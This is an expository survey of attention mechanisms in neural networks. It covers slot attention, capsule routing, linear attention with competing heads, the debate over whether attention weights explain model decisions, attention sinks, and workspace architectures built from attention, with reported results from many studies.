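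Slot attention works like a clustering algorithm, and Locatello and colleagues compare it to soft k-means. Each slot is a hypothesis about where the inputs came from, and $a_{ik}$ is the probability that slot $k$ produced input $i$. The algorithm assigns the inputs to slots, moves each slot towards the average of the inputs assigned to it, and repeats. When they reduced slot attention to a version of soft k-means, its score for finding objects in simple scenes fell from 98.8% to 75.5%, so the learned parts matter as well as the competition. When they instead applied softmax over the inputs, the slots could no longer influence each other and the model did much worse.

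Ordinary attention can also be described as clustering, with the roles exchanged. *Attention that does not Explain Away* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2020) treats the positions as cluster centres and the queries as data. Some position must account for each query, but a position need not account for any query, so it can receive negligible weight from all of them. In slot attention the inputs are the data, so the slots must account for every input.

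A small set of slots looks a little like a workspace with limited capacity, but the slots compete for contents and all the contents get in somewhere, whereas in global workspace theory the contents compete to enter the workspace and most fail. Slot attention also lacks the broadcast that the theory describes. A slot's contents affect the other slots only by changing how much of each input they can receive. Other designs use slots as a shared memory that modules write to, and these are closer to the theory.

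Capsule networks used this kind of competition earlier. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents one part or object, and each part should belong to only one whole. In *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020), each lower capsule predicts the vector of each higher capsule. Each prediction, called a vote, is scored by its dot product with the higher capsule's current vector. A softmax over the higher capsules then divides each lower capsule's weight among them, and each higher capsule adds up its weighted votes. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) points out that the higher capsules act as queries and the votes act as both keys and values.

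Each pair of capsules has its own learned matrix, so capsules specialise in particular kinds of object and can all start from zero. Slots share their matrices, so they need the random start. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Tsai and colleagues' capsule network classified 95.14% of images correctly with 1.8 million parameters, while a standard convolutional network with 11.2 million parameters scored 95.11%.

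### From simple shapes to photographs

Locatello and colleagues measured how well the masks matched the true objects, on a scale where 0% is a random grouping and 100% is perfect. The measure ignores the background, so it doesn't penalise a model for spreading the background over several slots. IODINE and MONet were the leading earlier methods.

| Images | Slot attention | IODINE | MONet |
|---|---|---|---|
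| Up to six 3D shapes (CLEVR6) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Overlapping flat shapes (Multi-dSprites) | 91.3% | 76.7% | 90.4% |
| Three Tetris-like blocks (Tetrominoes) | 99.5% | 99.2% | Not reported |

The Tetrominoes figure leaves out one of five training runs, in which the model divided the images into stripes. Nothing in the algorithm refers to objects, so it can group pixels by colour or region if that also helps to reconstruct the image. Slot attention took about 24 hours to train on the 3D shapes, compared with seven days for IODINE.

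After one round of competition, a slot could still hold parts of several objects, but by the second it had begun to specialise. Running more rounds than in training improved the masks, especially in scenes with more objects than the model had trained on.

Photographs are much harder. A later model, DINOSAUR, made progress by reconstructing the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for how well the best mask overlaps each object. On the VOC photographs, the original slot attention scored 24.6, DINOSAUR 44.0 and its successor SPOT 48.3.

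Even then, several slots often share one object. Chatzisavvas and colleagues merged slots that covered much the same area, which raised DINOSAUR's score to 47.8. On a related measure that groups objects by class, merging raised the score to 55, while switching off the surplus slots instead left it at about 51. The surplus slots therefore held useful information about the object, which the competition had split among several slots instead of assigning to one.

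If the aim is just to separate objects, general segmentation models now do it far better than slot models. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on computer-generated scenes of 11 to 23 objects. The best slot model scored 29.9 for overlap, while the segmentation models HQES and SAM scored 63.8 and 69.7. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only the segmentation models learn from images with object masks.

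Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, tested whether slots help with later tasks by giving a language model either seven slots or the ungrouped image features that the slots summarise. The model did better with the ungrouped features, both at writing captions (104.1 against 99.3) and at answering questions (49.3% against 47.5%). Using more slots, or dividing objects into parts, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Seven slots preserved most of the useful information, but grouping brought no advantage on these tasks. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues regard current object-centric learning as a useful bias under constraints, not a complete approach to vision.

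### How much a slot has claimed

Dividing by the slot's total in step 4 hides how well the slot did in the competition. Suppose slot A scores 0 with each of three inputs and slot B scores −5 with each. Slot A gets 99.3% of every input and slot B gets 0.7%. After the division, both slots have a weight of one third on each input, so they receive the same update.

Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, proved that no formula can recover a slot's share of the inputs from this weighted mean. They tried dividing instead by the number of inputs, which is the same for every slot. In the example, slot A's weights are then 0.331 each and slot B's are 0.002, so the size of the update reflects the slot's share of the inputs. In another version, the model learns the scaling during training.

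The models were trained on scenes with few objects, then tested with 24 slots on scenes with up to 23 objects. The scores measure agreement with the true objects, ignoring the background, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Weighted mean | Sum divided by number of inputs | Learned scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 objects, 11 slots | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Up to 6 objects, 11 slots | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
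| Up to 6 objects, 7 slots | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Both changes helped in every case, probably because extra slots that claim little no longer receive full-sized updates. Training with few slots helped about as much. However, the full results are less consistent than those in the table. On simple shapes, two of five runs with each new version divided the image by region instead of by object, and the researchers left those runs out. Scores that include the background also did not improve consistently.

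Locatello and colleagues tried a weighted sum and found that it performed worse than the mean. They apparently did not scale the sum down, and it can become very large with the 16,384 inputs of a CLEVR image.

### Normalising in both directions

Ding and colleagues put the same two steps into a transformer, with softmax over the queries followed by division by each query's total. They proved that each of $n$ positions then keeps a total weight of at least $1/n$ across all the queries. After the softmax, a position's shares add up to one. Each query's total is at most $n$, because each position contributes at most 1 to it, so the division shrinks each share by at most a factor of $n$. Ordinary attention has no such minimum, and in a model that answered questions about images, it gave most of the image regions a total weight below $10^{-8}$.

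The change slightly raised accuracy on questions about images, from 69.1% to 69.7%, and a score for answering questions about text, from 83.6 to 84.2. When Ding and colleagues let a model learn a mixture of the two methods, the image model soon used only the two-step version. A model that wrote headlines relied more on ordinary attention, which makes sense for a task that discards most of the text. Even for headlines, the two-step version alone did slightly better than ordinary attention alone.

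These models process their whole input at once. In a model that generates text from left to right, softmax over the queries would let later words change the weights of earlier ones. Ding and colleagues kept ordinary attention in the part of their model that generated the headlines.

After the two steps, each query's weights sum to one, but each position's weights no longer do. Repeating the steps brings both sums closer to one. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) recounts Sinkhorn's 1964 proof that, for any square table of positive numbers, this converges to a single table in which every row and column sums to one. Attention of this kind rules out strong sinks, because no position can receive 80% of the weight of two different queries. Heads therefore lose their usual way of doing nothing, which is to put most of their weight on a sink. Ding and colleagues found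 that extra rounds took more time without improving results.

### A read competition and a write competition

*Softmax Linear Attention* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses competition between receivers to repair a weakness of linear attention. Linear attention saves computation by dropping the softmax over positions. Each head adds the keys and values into one matrix of fixed size instead of storing them all, and later queries read from that matrix. A position's contribution does not depend on the other positions, and such models are often poor at finding one fact among many.

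Xu and colleagues make the heads compete instead. In a simplified form, head $h$ updates its matrix $M$ and computes its output $y$ at position $t$ by

$$M_{h,t} = M_{h,t-1} + g^K_{h,t}\, k_{h,t}^{\top} v_{h,t}, \qquad y_{h,t} = g^Q_{h,t}\, q_{h,t}\, M_{h,t}$$

A softmax over the heads produces the write gates $g^K$, which divide each new token among the heads' matrices. Xu and colleagues call this write competition. In read competition, a second softmax over the heads produces the read gates $g^Q$, which determine how strongly the current query reads from each matrix.

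For example, suppose a token has write gates of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 over four heads. If a later query has the same read gates, the products of the gates add up to 0.52. If the query's 0.7 is on a different head, they add up to 0.16. Xu and colleagues prove that as the gates become sharper, this sum approaches 1 when the largest read and write gates are on the same head, and 0 when they aren't.

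Write competition resembles slot attention because the receivers compete for each input. Two tokens stored in the same head still don't reduce each other's contributions, so write competition does not restore the competition between positions.

The researchers added the gates to three linear models with 340 million parameters. The retrieval column gives average accuracy on three tests of finding information in real documents.

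| Model | Retrieval, without and with gates | Perplexity, without and with gates |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 20.0% and 24.4% | 29.6 and 27.8 |
| Gated Linear Attention | 19.2% and 26.9% | 28.9 and 26.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 34.9% and 35.2% | 24.2 and 24.0 |
| Transformer with ordinary softmax | 49.5% (no gates) | 24.6 (no gates) |

The gates helped all three models, but on retrieval they closed only a small part of the gap to the transformer. Results on finding hidden facts were mixed. In texts of about 4,000 tokens, the gates raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 0% to 46.6% when the fact was a long random identifier, but lowered it from 67.8% to 57.0% when the fact was a number.

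In a smaller version of Gated Linear Attention, the improvement in perplexity grew from 2.4 with four heads to 6.7 with sixteen. That fits the idea that competition works better with more receivers to choose from, although the model without gates also got worse as the number of heads rose. These comparisons don't separate the effect of competition from that of adding a gate, and Qiu and colleagues' gates improved an ordinary transformer without competing with one another.

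## Whether attention weights show what a model used

Researchers often display attention weights as a map that shades each word or image patch by the weight it received. A high weight alone doesn't show that the model used that word or patch. For it to mean that the content gained access, in the sense of global workspace theory, three more things would have to be true. The position's value would have to add something to the residual stream. Later computation would have to use that addition, so that the model's output would differ without it. Many processes would also have to be able to read it.

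The first condition can fail even inside a single head, because a position contributes its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.2, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.18 and 0.5, so the first position contributes only about a third as much as the second, even though it looks nine times as important on an attention map.

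### The debate of 2019

The argument over attention maps began with models older than the transformer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, then use one softmax attention layer to combine the resulting vectors into an answer. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

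The first test ranked the words of each text in three ways: by attention weight, by the gradient of the answer with respect to each word, and by how much leaving the word out changed the answer. On the scale used to compare the rankings, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On film reviews, the ranking by weight scored 0.37 against the gradient ranking and about 0.3 against the leave-one-out ranking. On messages about baseball and hockey, both scores were around 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings usually agreed with each other better than either did with the ranking by weight.

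For the second test, they shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the answer. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01, and they often succeeded. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". An alternative set of weights favoured "was" and left the predicted probability unchanged. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them are strong evidence, and moving weight away from those words did change the answer.

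Jain and Wallace suspected the recurrent network was the cause, since it mixes information from the whole text into every position before attention begins. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers also mix positions, from the first attention layer onwards. By a later layer, the vector at "was" may contain information about "waste", so an attention map over the original words can also mislead.

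Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. Finding alternative weights for one text at a time does not show that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a weight map can be one of several explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

They proposed four tests. The simplest gave every word the same weight. On the sports messages, this lowered the score only from 0.942 to 0.934 (1 is perfect). The model hardly needed attention there, so the fact that it tolerates other weights is little evidence about whether attention weights show what a model used. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test trained the same model from eight random starts to measure how much the weights vary from the random start alone. They varied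 a lot for notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

In the third test, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to copy the first model's answers while using different attention weights. This worked, though for a given change in the answers, the weights changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple model that processes each word separately.

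| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter. On film reviews, the simple model did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, although the adversary classified reviews about as well as the original model.

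The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach the same answers with quite different attention weights, and warned researchers against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision. Trained weights are evidence about which words are useful for a task, but they don't establish that a particular answer depended on those words.

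### Weighting by the size of the value

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined how large the weighted vectors were in BERT, which neither side had considered. They multiplied each position's value, after the head's final matrix multiplication, by its attention weight and measured the length of the result.

In 992 passages from Wikipedia, the markers that separate passages received very large weights but contributed little, because heads that gave them more weight tended to have shorter values for them. The rank correlation between weight and value length was −0.69 for these markers and −0.06 for ordinary words. This supported the earlier guess that attention to the markers is a no-op. BERT also reduced the influence of common words through their values. Rarer words had longer values (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), but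 rarity was almost uncorrelated with weight (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested the measure against human judgement. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched each English word with the German word that contributed most to it and compared these pairs with pairs marked by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights alone and 25.0% using weighted values. Two older programs built for this task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Averaged over all layers, the error rate with weighted values was 60.4%, so most layers do not match words this way.

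### What the weights miss in large language models

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied which heads a model can do without on a given input. They compared 12 measures of inactivity in 14 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Some measures used the attention weights, such as the average weight on the first token, and others used the lengths of the value vectors or of the head's output. For each input, the researchers set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero and checked the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

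When heads were chosen by their weight on the first token, an average of 4.6% could be switched off while keeping accuracy within one percentage point. With the best of the other measures for each model, the average was 12.2%. Picking the best measure separately for each model somewhat inflates the second figure, but one measure, the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer, came first in 8 of the 14 models. The gap was widest in OLMo-2-7B-DPO, where the figures were 2.1% and 20.6%. In three models, weight on the first token did slightly better than the alternatives.

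Gu and colleagues found a sink in 99% of the heads of LLaMA3-8B, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off only 17% of the heads at a time in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Most heads that favour the first token on average must therefore still do something useful.

Length is not the whole story either, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how much of the output each position supplies:

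$$c_i = w_i \, \frac{\|v_i\|}{\|o\|} \cos(v_i, o)$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of position $i$ after the final matrix multiplication, $o$ is the output, and the bars denote length. The contributions sum to one but can be negative. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, if the two values point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. The position with weight 0.1 then contributes 1.56, and the one with weight 0.9 contributes −0.56.

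One study ranked tokens by four measures in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Ranking by raw attention weight identified the important tokens least well. Adding the length of the value vector helped, and adding its direction helped most. The ranking that included direction was also best at identifying tokens that the models could lose without harm. Part of the result is unsurprising, because deleting the vectors that make up most of a layer's output is bound to change that output, but the change need not have harmed the predictions.

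Cunningham and Muça Cirone's results complicate the account of sinks as empty. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value is short and points slightly away from the values of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they shrank this value towards zero in nearly all layers, predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels some of the noise from many small weights. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.9, a value of length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 would subtract 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 from what the other positions add in their common direction. Because they changed many layers at once, the experiment does not show how much any single head relies on this cancellation.

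### One pattern, two computations

An attention sink can also send the same content to every position, which is the opposite of a no-op. This happens when every position in a head attends to the sink and the sink's value vector is of ordinary size. Fesser and colleagues call such a sink a broadcast sink. Its attention map looks the same as a no-op sink's, so they distinguish the two by other measurements.

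One is the length of the sink's value compared with other values in the head. The other is the rank of the update. Put the vectors that the head adds at all positions into a table, one row per position. If the sink has nearly all the weight and its value is not small, each row is close to a multiple of that value. The researchers measure this with the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

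where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the table's singular values, from largest to smallest, which give the strength of the separate directions among its rows. The stable rank is 1 if every position receives the same content, up to scale, and 2 if the table has two equally strong directions. A no-op sink has a very short value, while a broadcast sink combines a value of ordinary length with a stable rank near 1.

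Adding the same vector to two positions leaves the difference between them unchanged, so a sink that broadcasts a shared update need not cause the over-mixing that evenly spread attention can.

Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on tasks that call for each behaviour. In the no-op task, a head had to leave some random tokens unchanged and act on others. Tokens to be left unchanged put 99.3% of their weight on a dedicated position, and the others put 1.2% there. That position's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting the vector to zero made no difference, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error from 0.02 to 0.50. The weight could therefore have carried content, and the output stayed small only because the value vector was close to zero.

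In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find one token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers put more than 90% of their weight on the right token. The researchers then replaced that token's value with the corresponding value from another sequence. If a layer carries the content, the output should change to match the other sequence's token. Replacing the value in the second layer reduced the error against that new target from 1.91 to 0.23, while replacing it in the first layer reduced the error only to 1.87.

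However, setting the same value to zero in the first layer raised the error on the original task from 0.05 to 4.37, so that layer also affected the output. The two layers had nearly identical weights but different functions, and only exchanging values showed which one delivered the content.

### Sinks in DINOv2

The pretrained models that Fesser and colleagues examined were all vision transformers, chiefly DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, each with its own position, and usually adds one extra position to summarize the whole image. In DINOv2, the summary position was the main sink in early layers, and image patches were the main sinks in deeper ones. Some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while heads next to them never had one.

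In the largest version, the sinks formed two groups. Those in early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected of no-op sinks. Those in deeper layers had values of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank near 1. Another version of the model has four registers, which are extra learned positions that correspond to no part of the image. The registers took over most of the sink weight and split into the same two groups, mostly no-op sinks.

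Interventions confirmed that the groups work differently. Emptying a no-op sink hardly changed the model's final representations, but emptying a broadcast sink, or removing the attention to it, changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with the head's average sink value, or with one from a different image, did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value, so these heads broadcast largely the same thing for every image.

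A workspace's broadcast changes with what the system perceives. The broadcast sinks tested in pretrained models also reach many positions at once, but they mostly deliver something closer to a learned constant. Only the small model trained on the broadcast task clearly sent content selected from its current input.

### A gate removes one kind of sink and adds the other

If no-op sinks exist to keep a head's output small, a gate on the output should make them unnecessary. Fesser and colleagues trained four vision transformers of the same basic design to see what happens to both kinds of sink. Two of the models had an extra shared pathway that pools all positions into one vector and adds it back to each position. These two also had a penalty for sending shared content through attention instead.

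| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Accuracy at classifying images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Shared pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate and shared pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, as expected, but broadcast sinks became about forty times as common. Adding the shared pathway removed most of the broadcast sinks. The model with the fewest broadcast sinks was the least accurate, so the number of sinks is a poor guide to how good a model is. Each design had only one training run, and the models with the pathway also started training with different settings.

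The evidence that the gate increases broadcast sinks is stronger than the evidence that it reduces no-op sinks. The table counts a sink when at least 90% of queries put at least half their weight on the same position. Under a stricter rule that requires this of every query, the ordinary model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so there were almost none for the gate to remove. Broadcast sinks still increased under this rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image.

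Some of these sinks may not broadcast, because the count classifies them only by the length of their values before the gate acts. A head with a gate can output almost nothing even when the sink's value is not close to zero, so the gate may be blocking some of the values counted as broadcasts. It is also unclear whether language models behave the same way. A similar gate tested by Qiu and colleagues greatly weakened the first-token sink in a language model, but they did not look for broadcast sinks elsewhere in the text.

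### Measuring more than the weights

Attention weights are more useful for ruling out a contribution than for establishing one. If a position has a weight of 0.001 and a value vector of length 5, it can add at most 0.005 through that head, though its content might still arrive through another head or through another position that already holds a copy. A high weight shows only that the position's key matched the query better than other keys did. The length and direction of the value vector are needed to tell whether the position added anything, and the rank of the head's update shows whether many positions received the same thing.

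Only an intervention can show whether later computation used what attention added. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) gives an example from a model that uses softmax to divide weight among the outputs of earlier layers instead of among positions. In one type of layer, the source with the most weight had 0.60 of the total, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25. The model's initial word vectors had less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered that log-probability by 6.38.

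Interventions can mislead too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a common programming error in which researchers try to switch off one head after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads, so they remove something else. It also recommends comparing the effect with that of similar interventions elsewhere, on data not used to choose the head, and measuring the model's confidence as well as its answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues switched heads off at the right point and compared the effect with that of switching off randomly chosen heads. But they relied on accuracy, which can stay the same while the model's confidence in its answers falls.

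Access in the workspace sense also requires that many processes can use the same content, which these experiments hardly test. A broadcast sink delivers a vector to many positions, but those positions may all use it for a single purpose. A more direct test would replace the content at its source and check whether several abilities, such as naming a thing and reasoning about it, change to match. The same test could be applied to the heads in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that relay the contents of its J-space, a set of internal patterns linked to words.

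## Workspaces built from attention, where modules compete to write

In an ordinary attention layer, each head sends its result only to the position the query came from, so there is no common store for all positions to read. Several research groups have built one. Most keep the softmax but compute the queries from the store, so the parts of the network compete to write to it.

### A few slots for the whole network

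Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, divide a network into modules. In a transformer, each position counts as a module. In other designs, a module is a small recurrent network that may, for example, follow one ball in a video. The workspace is a handful of slots, each holding one vector. At every layer or time step, the network goes through five steps:

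1. Each module computes a vector from its input.
2. The network computes a query from each slot, and a key and a value from each module. The scores are the usual scaled dot products.
3. For each slot, softmax turns the scores into weights over the modules. In a stricter version, only the $k$ modules with the highest scores take part, and the others get zero.
4. Each slot takes in the weighted sum of the values. A gate sets how much of its old content it keeps.
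5. Each module computes a query, compares it with keys from the slots, and adds a weighted sum of the slots' values to its own vector.

Steps 3 and 4 are the competition to write, and step 5 is the broadcast. In symbols, the weight of module $i$ in slot $j$ and the update of module $i$'s vector $h_i$ are

$$w_{ji} = \frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_{m \in F} e^{s_{jm}}}, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_j r_{ij}\, u_j$$

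Here $F$ is the set of modules that may write, $u_j$ is the value computed from slot $j$, and the weights $r_{ij}$ come from a second softmax, over the slots.

Suppose four modules have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for one slot. Ordinary softmax gives them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If only the top two may write, the weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0, so the slot still receives a mix of the two winners but nothing from the other modules.

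The workspace computes its queries from a few slots and runs the softmax over the modules, so a module that matches no slot well contributes almost nothing. Slot attention also computes its queries from slots, but its softmax runs over the slots, so every input contributes to at least one slot. The workspace's slots keep their contents from one stage to the next, and because the queries come from those contents, what is already in the workspace affects what can enter next.

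A slot can combine several modules' contents before any module reads them, whereas an ordinary head compares positions only in pairs. The workspace also needs fewer comparisons. With 100 modules, pairwise attention needs 10,000, while a workspace with eight slots needs 800 for writing and 800 for reading.

The broadcast is less uniform than in global workspace theory. All modules have access to the same slots, but each reads them with its own weights, so two modules can receive very different mixtures. In a model that generates text from left to right, a shared workspace would let later words influence earlier ones. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest a separate version of the workspace for each position, which makes it much less shared.

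### When a smaller store works better

The clearest evidence that limited capacity can help comes from a task of predicting the paths of bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to SCOFF, an earlier model whose modules communicate in pairs, and varied the number of slots. The middle column shows how well the model separated the balls from one another (1 is perfect).

| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
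|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

The workspace was hardly better than pairwise communication with ten slots, and worse with two. The extra parameters therefore cannot explain the improvement with five and eight. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a narrow channel makes the modules divide the work more cleanly. But the best number of slots may depend on how many objects the modules have to follow, and they varied the number of slots only on this task.

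Restricting writing to a few positions mattered less than the size of the workspace. In CATER, a set of videos in which objects move around a grid and sometimes cover each other, the model must predict which of 36 squares a target object ends up in. An ordinary transformer was right in 70.8% of videos. With a workspace, accuracy was 71.3% when all positions could write and 71.1% when only five could. Each figure has an uncertainty of up to 0.4 points, so the experiment does not show that either kind of competition helped or that one was better.

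The researchers trained a network of ten modules on one of three Atari games and then on one of twelve others. Over the 36 pairs, the median score with a workspace was 1.13 times the score without it on one game of the pair and 1.11 times on the other. Transformers with a workspace were also faster at learning to recognise equilateral triangles in images and to answer questions about simple shapes. Only a few parts of the image matter in these tasks, which may be why a bottleneck helps.

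### Later designs

*Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger store of 32 to 128 slots, each with a short vector of about 32 numbers. The store is added to the layers of a vision transformer, which keeps its ordinary attention. During training, patches from a whole batch of images compete with one another. In one setting, a bottleneck lets through 512 of about 32,800 patches. An extra training penalty discourages the slots from always selecting the same patches. Each update keeps 90% of a slot's old content.

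To read the store, the model moves each patch's vector towards the stored patterns it most resembles. It does this with a Hopfield network, a type of memory that completes a pattern from a partial or noisy version. The network runs for a single step, which is equivalent to softmax attention over the slots.

A six-layer version outperformed an ordinary twelve-layer vision transformer, and the model also beat Goyal and colleagues' design at answering questions about simple shapes. But the store stops changing once training ends, so a new image's patches can read it but cannot write to it. The competition therefore determines what the model learns, not which parts of the current image gain access. This makes the store closer to a long-term memory than to the theory's workspace.

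The Perceiver, which Andrew Jaegle and colleagues introduced in 2021, processes the current input through a bottleneck, a small set of vectors that repeatedly queries a large input, such as all the pixels of an image. Most of the processing happens in these vectors. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* (2023) reports that researchers tested the Perceiver on working memory and selective attention tasks and found that it implements global workspace theory. The paper also describes the Perceiver as having input and output modules, a shared workspace, and attention that moves data between them.

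The dispute is about broadcast. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Perceiver's small set of vectors reads from the input positions but does not maintain separate representations of the specialists. Without specialists that persist and take in the result, the Perceiver has the limited capacity of a workspace but only some of the recipients a workspace would broadcast to. Good performance on attention tasks shows that the Perceiver selects well, but not that it broadcasts.

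Other researchers connect modules that really are specialists. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) summarises work by Devillers and colleagues, who joined separately trained vision and language networks through a shared workspace. They also trained the system to translate a representation from one form to the other and back, which reduced the number of matching pictures and captions it needed.

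Some recent work adds a workspace to existing language models. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) attaches a small second network that rewrites stored keys and values each time the model finishes a reasoning step, but only those from recent steps and those the model has recalled. Fountas and colleagues, some of whom worked on that method, presented the Global Key-Value Workspace in 2026. As Huang and Wang describe it, the method selects some of the stored components, writes them to a workspace and broadcasts the result back to all components. The workspace improved reasoning. Selecting fewer components preserved much of the performance of a full broadcast with less computation, so the limit seems to have made the model more efficient but no better at reasoning, much like DeepSeek's shortlists.

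### Whether the modules use what they receive

A network with a workspace can solve its task without using the broadcast as the theory describes. One module might work out the whole answer and send it through the workspace for another to repeat, which He and Wu (2026) call relaying in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* In recombination, the receiving module combines the message with knowledge of its own. Cutting the connection doesn't show which of the two is happening, because the answer fails either way.

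AFGW is a small language model with four modules. One reads only who holds which object, another reads only where each person is, and two have no memory. For each word of the answer, the model runs four rounds. In each round, every module writes a message, softmax divides weight among the four messages and an empty option, and all the modules receive the same weighted mixture. The empty option allows the broadcast to be weak when no module has anything to send, like the extra term in the softmax denominator of some attention heads.

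The main test replaces one message with a message from another input. For example, in one input Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers take the message about the football's holder from the second input, insert it into the first, and ask where the football is. The answer is "room" if the receiver does not use the message, "kitchen" if it relays the second input's answer, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory.

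The four main models gave the third kind of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. Switching off the workspace reduced their accuracy on such questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, from about 98%. When He and Wu kept the inserted message but restored the receiver's original queries to its own memory, the effect was undone in all but one case. The broadcast therefore worked by changing what the receiving module looked up next.

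Other models with a workspace behaved differently. In one, where a single module could read all the records, the network barely used the broadcast. Two others differed only in their training data, yet one relayed information and the other recombined it. Higher accuracy with a workspace is the main evidence for the earlier designs, but it does not distinguish between these behaviors.

The results also raise doubts about how much the competition matters. He and Wu report that their findings hold across several ways of communicating. The designs they tested include one that fixes every share at one fifth, so nothing competes for the broadcast. With only four modules, a plain average may leave each message readable, but with thousands of modules it would not.

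### Counting the contests

An ordinary attention head and one of Goyal and colleagues' slots can apply the same softmax to the same sources. They differ in how many receivers have a fixed total of attention to distribute and in which components read the result.

| Design | Who competes to enter | Separate budgets for entry | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention layer | Positions | One per position and head | The position that the query came from |
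| Goyal and colleagues | Modules | One per slot and head | Every module, with its own weights |
| Perceiver | Input positions | One per stored vector and head | The stored vectors, then the output |
| AFGW | Four modules and an empty option | One per round | All four modules, identically |

A large language model might have 80 layers with 64 heads each. It then runs 80 × 64 = 5,120 softmax contests at every position, or 5.12 million for a text of 1,000 positions. Many models save memory by sharing keys and values among groups of heads, but, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) explains, they still compute a separate softmax for each query head.

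Different attention heads can give most of their weight to different tokens, or even to passages that contradict each other. One head may give 90% of its weight to a name while another in the same layer gives 90% to a comma, and the layer adds both results to the residual stream.

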